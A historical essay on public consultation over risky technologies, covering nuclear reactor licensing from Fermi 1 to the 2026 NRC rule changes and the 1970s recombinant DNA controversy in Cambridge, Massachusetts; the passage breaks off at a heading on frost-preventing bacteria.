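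The two sides were far from equal, however. In December Price had told AEC employees not to testify voluntarily for anyone but the agency, and warned its consultants that they could face criminal prosecution if they did. The general manager narrowed the warning in late January, but no atomic expert volunteered to testify for the unions. The unions' lawyers asked for 73 classified documents. The AEC refused to let them see secret material without security clearances, but it declassified all or part of 58 of the documents. Midway through the hearing, the AEC also signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million in research and other help, but Congress declined to fund the contract.

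The commissioners upheld their own permit in December 1958, more than two years after the unions had objected, and confirmed that decision the following May. The company kept building in the meantime. The commissioners also required it to report on safety research every three months and on its finances every six.

In 1960 a federal appeals court ruled the permit illegal by two votes to one. The majority held that the AEC had to make the same finding of safety before construction as before operation, and that it needed "compelling reasons" to put a reactor near so many people. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling on June 12, 1961, by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that the AEC could postpone its definitive safety finding until it licensed operation, because engineers might solve outstanding problems during construction. The Court left the AEC to decide whether the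 reactor was safe.

Justice William O. Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The AEC had answered that the company was knowingly risking its own money. Brennan was right that nobody could have proved a new design safe on paper. But Douglas had seen a practical problem, which was that the neighbours could test the evidence properly only when refusing the plant would be most expensive.

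Fermi 1 began operating in 1963. On October 5, 1966, a piece of zirconium sheet came loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Engineers had added the sheet late in the design as a safety measure, and it was the kind of trivial detail Brooks had warned about. The operators shut the reactor down, and no dangerous release reached the public. The company repaired the reactor, ran it again from 1970, and closed it permanently in 1972. The accident showed that the advisers had reason to be uncertain, though the absence of a dangerous release gave some support to the AEC's confidence that the plant could contain a failure.

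### What the Price-Anderson Act gave and took away

While the Fermi hearing was under way, Congress was trying to solve the problem of insuring reactors. Insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor disaster, and manufacturers would not build without full cover. A General Electric executive told the Joint Committee that if Congress did not act, his company would stop work on the Dresden plant, which it was building for the utility Commonwealth Edison.

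The AEC had asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory to study how bad an accident might be. Their report, published in March 1957, is known by its document number, WASH-740. It considered a reactor producing 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, about thirty miles from a major city, that had run for 180 days and built up a nearly full stock of fission products. In the worst of the three cases studied, half of that stock escaped into the air. The scientists estimated that this would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000, and cause between $500,000 and about $7 billion in property damage, depending mostly on the weather. If the containment building held, they expected no injuries among the public.

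The scientists could not calculate how likely the worst case was. A few experts gave them guesses, ranging from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year, which the study described as having "no demonstrable basis in fact". It then combined the most pessimistic guess with a hundred reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident:

100 reactors × 1/100,000 per year × 3,000 deaths = 3 deaths per year on average

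Spread over the population of the United States, that came to about one chance in fifty million per person per year, compared with one in 5,000 for a fatal car accident. Even if the guesses were right, the comparison understated the danger to people who lived downwind of a plant, since they would bear most of it. A resident of Monroe, Michigan, had no reason to average their risk with that of someone in rural Nevada.

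The Price-Anderson Act, which President Eisenhower signed on September 2, 1957, required reactor operators to buy private insurance and promised up to $500 million more from the government. With the $60 million of private insurance then available, the total was $560 million, and the Act limited liability to that sum. Brookhaven's worst case would therefore have left victims with about eight cents for every dollar of property damage, unless Congress voted more. On their behalf, Congress had given up the right to sue for the full amount in exchange for this coverage, without which a bankrupt utility might have paid them even less.

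Senator Anderson used the bill to change licensing as well. He had been angry about Fermi 1, and the AEC wanted the insurance badly enough to accept his amendments. The amendments made the safety committee permanent by law, required it to review every power reactor application, and made its reports public. They also required a public hearing on each application, whether or not anyone had objected. The AEC had opposed compulsory hearings as slow and thought publication would make the advisers less frank.

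Representative Chet Holifield wanted to go further and bar the AEC from licensing a reactor if the safety committee's report was adverse. The House, which struggled to keep a quorum during the debate, overwhelmingly rejected the idea. After 1957, neighbours could read the committee's doubts, but neither they nor the committee could stop a plant.

### What a hearing let residents do

A licensing hearing resembles a trial more than a town meeting. To take part, a resident must see the official notice, file a petition on time, show how the plant could affect them, and set out specific objections, called contentions. If the hearing judges admit a contention, the resident can obtain documents, call expert witnesses, cross-examine the company's engineers and eventually go to court. The agency must base its decision on the evidence in the record.

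This is more than consultation, since officials must answer the objections and a court can check whether they followed the law. But it is much less than consent, because licensing can go ahead if nobody petitions. In 1962 Congress also dropped the compulsory hearing before an operating licence, leaving affected people to request one.

Critics usually say that hearings rarely changed a decision. At Fermi 1 the reasons were fairly plain. The AEC, which judged the objections, had already approved the plant and was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. Its staff had spent many months settling problems with the company in private, and by the time residents arrived there was little that both were willing to reopen. The objectors had to pay for their own lawyers and find experts in a field where most worked for the AEC or its contractors.

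Congress dealt with one of those problems in 1974, when it split up the AEC and gave licensing to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which did not have to promote reactors. Refusals were still very rare. In January 1984 a licensing board denied an operating licence to the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the checks on contractors' work. The board approved the plant later that year, after more inspections and hearings.

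Counting refusals understates what hearings did. The Fermi case made dozens of documents public, put the advisers' reservations on the record, and led to the 1957 reforms. A company that expects hostile questions may also fix a fault before anyone asks about it, which the count misses. But a neighbour who did not want the plant at all could expect very little from a hearing.

### Three Mile Island and the emergency zones

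On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread their instruments, and about half the reactor core melted. For days, state officials could not get a consistent account of the danger. On the third day the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. Roughly 140,000 people left the area, far more than the advice covered.

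Before the accident, the NRC had required detailed emergency plans only for a small area around a plant. In 1980 it adopted rules based on two larger zones:

- Within about 10 miles, officials plan to shelter or evacuate people who might breathe in radioactive material or be exposed to a passing cloud. Operators must send residents safety information every year and have a system, usually sirens, that can alert them within about 15 minutes.
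- Within about 50 miles, officials plan to protect food and water. This includes milk, which nobody at Hanford had considered when they released iodine over the local farms in 1949.

The leaflets give residents prior notice, and the sirens alert them to an incident quickly enough to be useful. The old formula was meant to keep people away from reactors, whereas these rules allowed for people living nearby and prepared them to leave.

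The rules also gave local governments a power over licensing that Congress had not deliberately granted. The NRC could license a plant to operate only if it found reasonable assurance that people could and would be protected in an emergency, which normally depended on county police, bus drivers and hospitals. Although a county could not veto a reactor, it could make that finding harder to reach by refusing to help plan for an accident.

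### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company was building the Shoreham nuclear plant in Suffolk County, New York, on Long Island's north shore about 60 miles east of Manhattan. The island is narrow, its main roads were already crowded, and many residents would have had to drive towards New York City to escape an accident. In February 1983 the county legislature declared by 15 votes to 1 that no plan could evacuate people safely, and the county refused to take part in one. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

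The company wrote a plan that used its own employees to direct traffic, but a state court ruled that the company had no legal authority to do police work. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so it could assume that local officials would do their best in a real emergency, whatever they had said beforehand. The assumption was probably true, but it made refusing less effective. The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989.

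By then the company had agreed to give up the plant. It had spent more than $5 billion and was close to bankruptcy, and the state offered to let it charge higher electricity rates if it sold Shoreham for one dollar. The reactor had run only in low-power tests and never supplied customers commercially. The delay and expense caused by the county's refusal, rather than a legal veto, kept the plant from opening. Long Island's electricity customers, including those who had wanted the plant, paid for much of it over the following decades.

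Shoreham is the closest American reactor licensing has come to collective consent. An elected body refused on behalf of the whole county, and the plant did not operate, but the refusal came when the reactor was almost finished. If the county had been able to refuse before construction, it could have avoided most of the cost. It might also have refused for less careful reasons, since a legislator risks very little by rejecting an unbuilt plant.

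### When fear does not count

Three Mile Island had a second, undamaged reactor, and after the accident the NRC considered letting it restart. In 1982 voters in three nearby counties opposed the restart by a wide margin in a non-binding referendum. A residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy, argued that a restart would cause severe anxiety and damage the community. It wanted the NRC to assess those effects under the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1970 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental consequences of major decisions.

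In April 1983, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* that regulators did not have to consider the psychological harm that restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island might cause its neighbours. The justices accepted that such harm could be real and that the National Environmental Policy Act covered human health. But they held that an agency must assess only effects closely tied to a change in the physical environment. They reasoned that the risk of an accident is not itself such a change, so distress caused by the risk was too remote. The reactor restarted in 1985.

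The practical case for the ruling is strong. Nearly every federal project frightens somebody, and an agency with no way to measure fear could spend years studying it. But the ruling excluded a harm that residents were already experiencing, while the agency still had to study accidents that might never happen. It was also hard to tell people that their distrust was irrelevant after officials had concealed radioactive releases for decades. The Court said that anyone who objected to the risk itself should take the matter to elected politicians, as residents of Long Island were then doing.

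### Faster reviews, 2025 and 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed several executive orders intended to speed up nuclear power. One of them, Executive Order 14300, required the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Another required the Department of Energy to set up a pilot programme for reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal of at least three sustaining a chain reaction by July 4, 2026. In August 2025, the department chose eleven projects from ten companies.

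The pilot programme matters most for the neighbours' rights because the department authorizes these test reactors itself. They do not need an NRC licence, so people nearby do not get the NRC hearing that comes with one. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that makes it easier for a company to rely on an earlier authorization by the Department of Energy or the Department of War when seeking a commercial licence for the same design. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor* (2026), which carries the agency's announcement, the company must still meet every NRC requirement and identify any differences in design, site or hazards. The NRC had proposed the rule in April and received 136 separate comments.

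Using real test results is sensible, and the safety committee had asked for them in 1956, but its most cautious members wanted a full-scale prototype at a remote site first. Under the new arrangement, people living near the first reactor of a design can have fewer formal rights than people living near the tenth, although the first is the most likely to behave unexpectedly. Many of the pilot reactors are small, which reduces the possible harm and is the best argument for treating them differently.

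The NRC has also changed its own hearings. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes three hearing tracks, intended to finish most disputes in about a year and the simplest in six months. Each hearing notice must give a target completion date. Hearings will begin as soon as practicable after the judges admit a contention, whereas they often used to wait until NRC staff finished their technical review. The agency expected the rule to take effect in early December 2026 and apply to hearing opportunities that open from then on.

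Faster hearings could help objectors as well as companies. The unions at Fermi 1 waited more than two years for a ruling while the plant was being built, and an early hearing reduces the momentum toward approval that Douglas described. But residents may now have to argue their case before they can read the staff's finished safety analysis. A volunteer group will also find a six-month schedule harder to meet than a company with full-time lawyers will.

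The safety advisers will also do less. In November 2026 the NRC announced that they would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). A design as unusual as Fermi 1 should still qualify, but for more familiar designs, residents may lose an independent report that Anderson's amendments gave them. A much broader rewrite of the licensing and oversight rules has been under way since September. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes it as another step in carrying out the president's order.

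People near a proposed commercial reactor can still expect a public notice, a chance to petition for a hearing and, if the judges admit their contentions, a ruling on them. The new hearing rule leaves the safety standards for a licence unchanged. The power that Suffolk County used, refusing to take part in emergency planning, is less secure. Since 2023 the NRC has let developers of small and novel reactors base the size of the emergency zone on the radiation dose an accident could cause. If the zone ends at the site fence, the NRC requires no radiological emergency plan for the area outside, so there is no required plan for the county to reject.

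## Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge review board, 1974 to 1981

No federal agency licensed biology laboratories in the early 1970s. A university could start a new kind of experiment on its own authority, and people living nearby could not request a hearing. So when biologists learned to move genes from one species to another, it was largely up to them whether anyone outside their field heard about the risks.

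The technique is called recombinant DNA. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually contains the instructions for making one protein. Bacteria carry some of their genes on small loops of DNA called plasmids. A researcher opens a plasmid with an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular sequence, then uses the same enzyme on DNA from another organism. The cut ends match, so the foreign piece joins the loop. The researcher puts the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the new gene each time it divides.

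The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge* (Berger, 1978) set out the main fears. A gene that was harmless in its original organism might make *E. coli* cause disease. A bacterium built to produce insulin might get into a person and cause insulin shock. Escaped bacteria could also multiply, and nobody could recover them.

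### The scientists' own halt

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who had heard about the plan from one of Berg's students, telephoned to object. Berg asked other colleagues what they thought and postponed that part of the work.

The problem returned in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer told a conference about an enzyme that made splicing DNA much easier. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Those still there on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and they published the request as a letter in *Science*.

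The Academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 his committee asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiments until the dangers were better understood. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. The moratorium was voluntary. Berger could find no earlier case of working researchers calling for a halt to their own experiments.

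Berg's committee announced its request at a press conference, whereas the physicists who asked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere had worked in secret. Newspaper readers could now learn that these experiments were possible and that some of the people who understood them best were uneasy, but not whether anyone planned to do one in their town.

### Asilomar

Berg's committee had also called for an international meeting, which opened on February 24, 1975, at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast. About 90 American scientists and 60 from twelve other countries attended. Berg had made the final choice of whom to invite. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that companies and government agencies had people there too. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. A few lawyers gave talks.

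Fredrickson, who was about to become director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, describes the scientists as the elite of their field and says that none attended as delegates of an organization. So nobody spoke for laboratory technicians, who would handle the bacteria every day, or for the towns around the laboratories. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had grown out of the antiwar movement, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely alone and asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The organizers handed out copies on the third morning, but the participants never formally discussed it.

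That evening, Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the scientists that the public would insist on being involved, in practice through government and the law. Another law professor, Roger Dworkin, described the lawsuits they might face and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might even have final authority over their rules. According to Fredrickson, these talks made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had started.

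The next morning they voted overwhelmingly for a sentence proposed by Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Four or five people opposed the full statement at the end, among them James Watson, who had signed the call for a halt but now wanted it lifted without broad categories of restriction. The participants had debated the conditions for going ahead without seriously considering whether to go ahead at all.

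### The federal guidelines of 1976

An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the following day, then spent over a year turning it into guidelines, which the agency released on June 23, 1976. Most of the committee's members were scientists who already used the technique or planned to, according to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an account by two members of Science for the People.

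The guidelines banned some experiments, such as cloning the genes for botulinum toxin. For the rest, they relied on two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1 to P4:

- P1 was an ordinary laboratory using standard precautions, and P2 was somewhat stricter.
- P3 required controlled access and a warning sign, with air pressure kept low so that air flowed into the room or cabinet rather than out of it.
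- P4 added airlocks, showers, a change of clothes, and treatment of the waste and the outgoing air.

Biological containment meant using bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Its second level, EK2, required a specially weakened strain of *E. coli*. A researcher might be able to offset the risk from a piece of DNA by using a more secure laboratory, a weaker bacterium or both.

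The required containment was generally stricter for DNA from closer relatives of humans, so monkey DNA called for more than fly DNA. Berger pointed out that no experiment had validated the assumption that DNA from closer relatives was more dangerous, and that this assumption ignored possible harm to crops and livestock. It was still a reasonable first guess, since the rules restricted the experiments that might have corrected it.

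The guidelines applied only to people with NIH grants, and the only penalty for breaking them was losing the grant. A drug company could ignore them. Each university needed a committee, then usually called a biohazards committee, to oversee the work, but the university did not need to ask the city.

### A notice in the classified advertisements

Harvard University wanted to convert part of its Biological Laboratories in Cambridge, Massachusetts, into a P3 laboratory. The city's construction rules required a public meeting, which the university advertised in the classified pages of the *Cambridge Chronicle* on February 19, 1976. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the notice announced a plan to "renovate" space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids". It did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came to the meeting.

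Harvard had given the notice the law required, but a resident who saw it would have learned little, much as the farmer would from a letter about "routine virology".

Residents found out about the planned laboratory because Harvard's biologists disagreed over it. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building could catch something, and Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if the university built the laboratory. Some of the critics were close to Science for the People. That spring, the group's members at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also in Cambridge, surveyed 150 technicians, students and others. The survey drew attention to poor safety training and a lack of clean places to eat.

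When a Harvard committee met to review the project, worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann. On June 8 the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. Trying to explain why Cambridge was not a special case, Daniel Branton, who chaired the university's biohazards committee, had told its reporters that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world". The city manager said the city did not need to get involved because nobody had raised a health issue.

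One of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries showed him the article. Vellucci had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. He plainly enjoyed the new quarrel, but he also represented East Cambridge, an industrial district where people had long complained that others decided what was built next to their homes. He suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work there.

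### The hearings and the halt

The city council held its first hearing on June 23, 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. High school students opened it by singing "This Land Is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, and residents packed the hall. Mayor Vellucci asked whether a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated part of the country would be safer than a P3 laboratory in a crowded city, which was the AEC's old argument for keeping reactors far from towns. He also asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, who lived in Brookline, how he would feel if the laboratory were there. The dean admitted he would sympathize with the mayor.

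Vellucci also kept bringing up the sewers. The scientists had discussed the laboratory as a sealed space that might leak, but he talked about it as a building with drains, in a neighbourhood where he remembered seeing the Charles River full of dead fish. Scheffler argues that this turned a question of national research policy into one of local public health. This mattered legally because Massachusetts cities had broad powers to stop anything that might injure public health.

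At a second hearing on July 7, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments, though some later accounts describe it as a ban on all recombinant DNA work. The group thought it was a mistake to exempt the supposedly safer experiments, because if the NIH ratings were wrong, these might pose a greater risk, as they took place behind fewer barriers. It also complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides.

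The council called this a "good faith" moratorium, and the universities complied. It was the first case in this history of researchers waiting at a local government's request. The council then had to decide how a group of non-biologists could judge whether the work was safe.

### Nine citizens

The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In City of Cambridge (1976), his letter announcing the members, Sullivan said he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected it to become a contest for the neutral votes. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the dispute had started among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not made up their minds.

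He chose nine residents instead. They included a nun who worked as a hospital board's secretary, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor, a former councillor and a local activist from East Cambridge. Another member, Sheldon Krimsky, taught at Tufts University and was sympathetic to Science for the People. The city's health commissioner gave up his vote to avoid a conflict of interest, which left four men and four women as voting members. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, then became chairman.

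The board was not a random sample of the city, and some of its members were familiar with medicine. But none of them did recombinant DNA research or depended on Harvard or MIT being allowed to do it.

Sullivan asked them only to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. They could hire consultants, request laboratory plans and obtain reports from the universities' biohazards committees. They met about every two weeks for more than four months, heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, and deliberated for another 25 hours. The witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. *From Controversy to Cure* recounts that Phillip Sharp, an MIT biologist, showed the members around and explained what his colleagues wanted to do.

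The members could not check an expert's biology, but they could ask about the evidence and assumptions behind it. Krimsky, in comments printed alongside Park and Thacher's article, recalled that supporters of the research argued from analogy, evolutionary theory and a small amount of data. Some members doubted that a weakened bacterium would behave in a busy laboratory as it had in an ideal test. Hearing opposing scientists helped because each side pointed out the other's assumptions. The board would have had much less basis for its questions if it had heard only from Harvard and NIH.

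According to Scheffler, the board wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. No laboratory could have met that standard literally, so the members added safeguards to the federal ones and then voted unanimously to let the work go ahead.

They sent their report to the health commissioner on December 21, 1976, and the council received it on January 5. Dalton found in *DNA, Eventually* that the report pleased both George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it. Vellucci was not pleased and wanted to extend the moratorium by another 90 days, but the council extended it by only 30.

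In the report, the members also argued for a general principle that neither curiosity nor the prospect of benefits could justify exposing the public to risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". This principle requires collective consent, but the members did not propose a referendum, and in practice the nine councillors decided for everyone.

### What the ordinance added

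On February 7, 1977, Vellucci proposed a complete ban on the research and lost. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that he then voted with the other councillors for the board's rules and filed an affidavit recording his objections. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, regardless of who funded them. Violators could be fined $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

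It also went beyond the guidelines in several ways:

- All P3 experiments had to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 standard. The ordinance banned anything that called for stricter containment than this combination.
- If NIH later decided that an experiment needed less containment, a new city committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge.
- Institutions had to write a safety manual, train everyone in the laboratory and, as far as technology allowed, check whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines.
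- Institutions had to investigate any unusual illness among workers and report it to the health commissioner.
- Each institution's own biohazards committee had to include technicians and at least one person from the community with no tie to the institution, approved by the city's health board.

The city committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories, so the local government would have prior notice of each project and receive a report if a worker fell ill. The ordinance did not require anyone to notify nearby residents.

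The rule about bacteria had come from a University of Michigan study. Hayes explained that some experiments then requiring P4 might later require only P3, and that a weaker strain was an extra precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher". Meselson thought the combination strict enough for P4 work. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that the fiercest argument on the night of the vote was about who should pay for the city committee. Vellucci wanted the universities to pay, but another councillor thought funding their own regulator would be a conflict of interest.

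### Other cities and Congress

Ann Arbor, home of the University of Michigan, had taken up the question first. Early in 1976, faculty member Susan Wright and several colleagues challenged the university's plan for a recombinant DNA facility. The university responded with a two-day public forum that drew more than 600 people. Two faculty committees then approved the research almost unanimously. The consultation was extensive, and residents heard critics from all over the country, but the university kept the decision.

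The National Library of Medicine lists Berkeley and San Diego alongside Cambridge as cities that tried to regulate research at their local universities. Princeton, New Jersey, also appointed a citizens' committee and later passed an ordinance. The prospect of local rules in Berkeley led Cetus, one of the first biotechnology firms, to put its recombinant DNA laboratories next door in Emeryville. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them.

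Many scientists worried more about having to follow different rules in each city than about any one city's rules. Some who had opposed any law now wanted a federal one, provided that it overrode city rules. Drug companies generally agreed. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that Harvard lobbied for federal control largely because of its trouble with Cambridge.

Congress could not agree on whether to let communities set stricter rules than the federal government's. Senator Edward Kennedy's 1977 bill would have allowed it. In March 1978 the House Commerce Committee approved a bill that would have barred states and cities from setting their own standards. Two weeks later a House science subcommittee backed a version that let states regulate only where "necessary" to protect health. *Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research* explains that "necessary" usually calls for strict proof,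 which a city worried about an unknown hazard would have found hard to supply.

Liability was another point of disagreement. Litton Industries, a government contractor, withdrew from a project to run a P4 laboratory in Maryland because it could not get insurance, and a federal task force worried that unlimited liability would stop some work. Park and Thacher thought this could lead to another Price-Anderson Act, the law that limits liability for nuclear accidents. Kennedy's bill would have kept the right to sue.

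None of these bills passed. By the summer of 1977 many molecular biologists were saying publicly that they and their colleagues had exaggerated the dangers, and specialists meeting that year in Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the idea that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become an epidemic germ. This weakened the case for a new federal law, and the local ordinances survived because Congress did not pass one.

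Local limits on research turned out to have a strong legal basis. In the mid-1980s Arthur D. Little, a Cambridge consulting firm studying toxic chemicals for the Department of Defense, sued over a city ban on handling them. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the ban and ruled that local health authorities did not even have to give reasons. Cambridge could therefore forbid an experiment outright, while Suffolk County could stop a reactor only by making it slow and expensive to license.

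### Outsiders on biosafety committees

The federal guidelines of 1976 required a committee at each institution but did not require it to include anyone from outside. Cambridge added that requirement in February 1977. One of the House bills that year would have reserved a third of the seats for outsiders. When NIH revised its guidelines at the end of 1978, it required that at least a fifth of the members have no other connection with the institution. NIH also broadened its own national committee around this time. The local committees became known as institutional biosafety committees, and American institutions that receive NIH money for recombinant DNA research must still have one.

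It is unclear how much Cambridge contributed to this, since Congress was also pressing for it. But the city had shown that a university could seat an outsider and continue its research.

An outside member can read a proposal and ask awkward questions about it before the experiment starts, an opportunity the mayor of Chicago did not have in 1942. But the member has only one of several votes on a committee that the institution appoints. Neighbours do not elect this person and may not know the member's name. The experiment can go ahead without their consent, and they get no notice of it unless the committee publishes its work. Members also need some training to do the job well. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *2023 Cambridge Biosafety Forum* (2023) offered a session on the role of community members, with a mock committee meeting. How well the committees work today is disputed.

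### How much time the city cost

With its extensions, the moratorium lasted seven months, but it delayed the universities by much less. MIT's new P3 laboratories had been ready since late December 1976, so MIT lost about six weeks. Harvard's would not be finished until June 1977, so the moratorium did not delay their opening.

The ordinance probably did more to slow individual researchers than the moratorium had. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had helped organize Asilomar, complained to his provost that Cambridge was forbidding work that was "legal by NIH" standards. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took some of his gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory. Melvin Chalfen, the city's health commissioner, conceded that many biologists felt severely handicapped. He thought that if safe enough bacteria did not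 exist, the researchers had a reason to create them.

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who later served on NIH's national committee, estimated in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the federal rules together delayed the research nationwide by two or three years at most. He blamed the length of the delay partly on the lack of a clear procedure for revising the guidelines. Without one, precautions can easily stay in place after the fear behind them has passed, and the Cambridge ordinance made this slightly worse by adding a second body that had to agree to changes.

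### Was the hazard overstated?

Walters also concluded that the research had turned out to pose no unique dangers. NIH relaxed its rules quickly in the early 1980s, and the number of experiments grew enormously without the epidemics that people had feared. This is stronger evidence than the lack of disasters in the late 1970s, which might have been due to the safeguards. For ordinary experiments, at least, the original estimates of danger were too high.

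The caution of 1974 was still reasonable. As Walters argues, nobody then had a firm basis for estimating the risk, and laboratory workers had caught infections from more familiar germs. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA from the start, thinks people were too frightened of accidents and paid almost no attention to the risk that somebody would deliberately alter an organism to do harm. If he is right, both the experts and the citizens neglected that risk.

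A sharper criticism is that the Cambridge board merely approved the P3 laboratories the scientists already wanted. *Time*, in *Doomsday*, described the new standards as only slightly stricter than the federal ones. Sullivan's instructions kept the board from considering larger questions, such as who would profit from genetic engineering and what people might eventually use it for. Park and Thacher, who admired the board, thought a committee under so much outside attention could hardly have strayed far from a moderate position.

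This criticism has some merit, but Baltimore and Chalfen would not have written as they did about an empty gesture. The board also had a real choice, because the city it was advising could have banned the research, and the mayor was trying to do so. Krimsky, who had no wish to please Harvard, voted with the others. The board heard both sides before approving the research and attached conditions that the applicants disliked, so it was not obviously captured by them.

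The complaint about timing is fairer. By the time the board met, Harvard had designed its laboratory and applied for money to build it, and researchers at both universities were already doing P1 and P2 work. Ackermann said that the city couldn't stop the research, and that scientists shut out of their laboratories would do it "in their basements in Belmont". Someone who believes that is likely to vote for regulation over a ban, whatever the evidence on safety.

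### Why companies moved in

Gilbert and his colleagues had warned that local rules would do harm, but Cambridge later became the centre of one of the world's densest clusters of biotechnology companies. In 2008 the researchers Maryann Feldman and Nichola Lowe argued that the ordinance helped anchor the industry there because it gave companies a settled rule. Scheffler has since tested that idea against company records.

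Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, looked for an American site in 1980. One of its investors warned against Cambridge because of the city committee. But the company found nothing suitable in neighbouring Somerville, and officials in Malden were uneasy about the work. An executive wrote that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while the surrounding towns remained uncertain. The Cambridge ordinance had been so neglected that the council accidentally repealed it in 1978, and Biogen helped to revive it.

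The new version passed in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. It covered large-scale manufacturing and made companies share the cost of enforcement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Biogen accepted inspections and health monitoring but would not accept an annual review of its permit, because the city could then have withdrawn permission after the company had spent millions on the building.

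The Genetics Institute, founded by another Harvard scientist, Mark Ptashne, first looked for a site in cities that had no recombinant DNA rules. In Somerville, 200 residents came to question the project in early 1981. Ptashne said he would be willing to swallow anything the laboratory made, but the residents were not reassured, and the company gave up on the site. In Boston it met hundreds more residents, who were already fighting a hospital power plant and wanted the city to monitor laboratory sewers. The company opened there but moved to Cambridge in 1982.

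These cases support Feldman and Lowe up to a point. When companies compared neighbouring cities, a strict written rule deterred them less than the prospect of a future dispute. But the cases do not show that the rule brought the industry to the area. Biogen's scientific advisers insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, which by itself almost required the company to locate in Cambridge. Companies also flourished around San Francisco, where some had moved specifically to avoid regulation.

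The companies valued the 1981 ordinance largely because it settled the question. It gave residents most of their influence before a company built, and much less once the company was operating. Many residents no longer seemed to want that influence. The city had lost factories and needed the taxes, and nobody came to object when Biogen applied in May 1982 to build a pilot manufacturing plant. At the ribbon-cutting a year later, Vellucci joked about the taxes the company would be paying.

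The closest thing to an emergency came on June 4, 1982, when a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company told the public that the bacteria were not dangerous, and as far as anyone knows they harmed nobody. City officials still wanted an explanation, and Biogen's president took water samples from the sewers near the laboratory.

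## Open-air tests of organisms and climate methods, 1983 to 2026

Unlike the accidental escape of bacteria down Biogen's sink, an open-air test releases something on purpose, so researchers cannot promise the neighbours that walls and filters will contain it. The federal DNA guidelines of 1976 temporarily ruled out such releases, but by 1983 NIH was prepared to approve them one at a time.

### Frost-preventing bacteria in California

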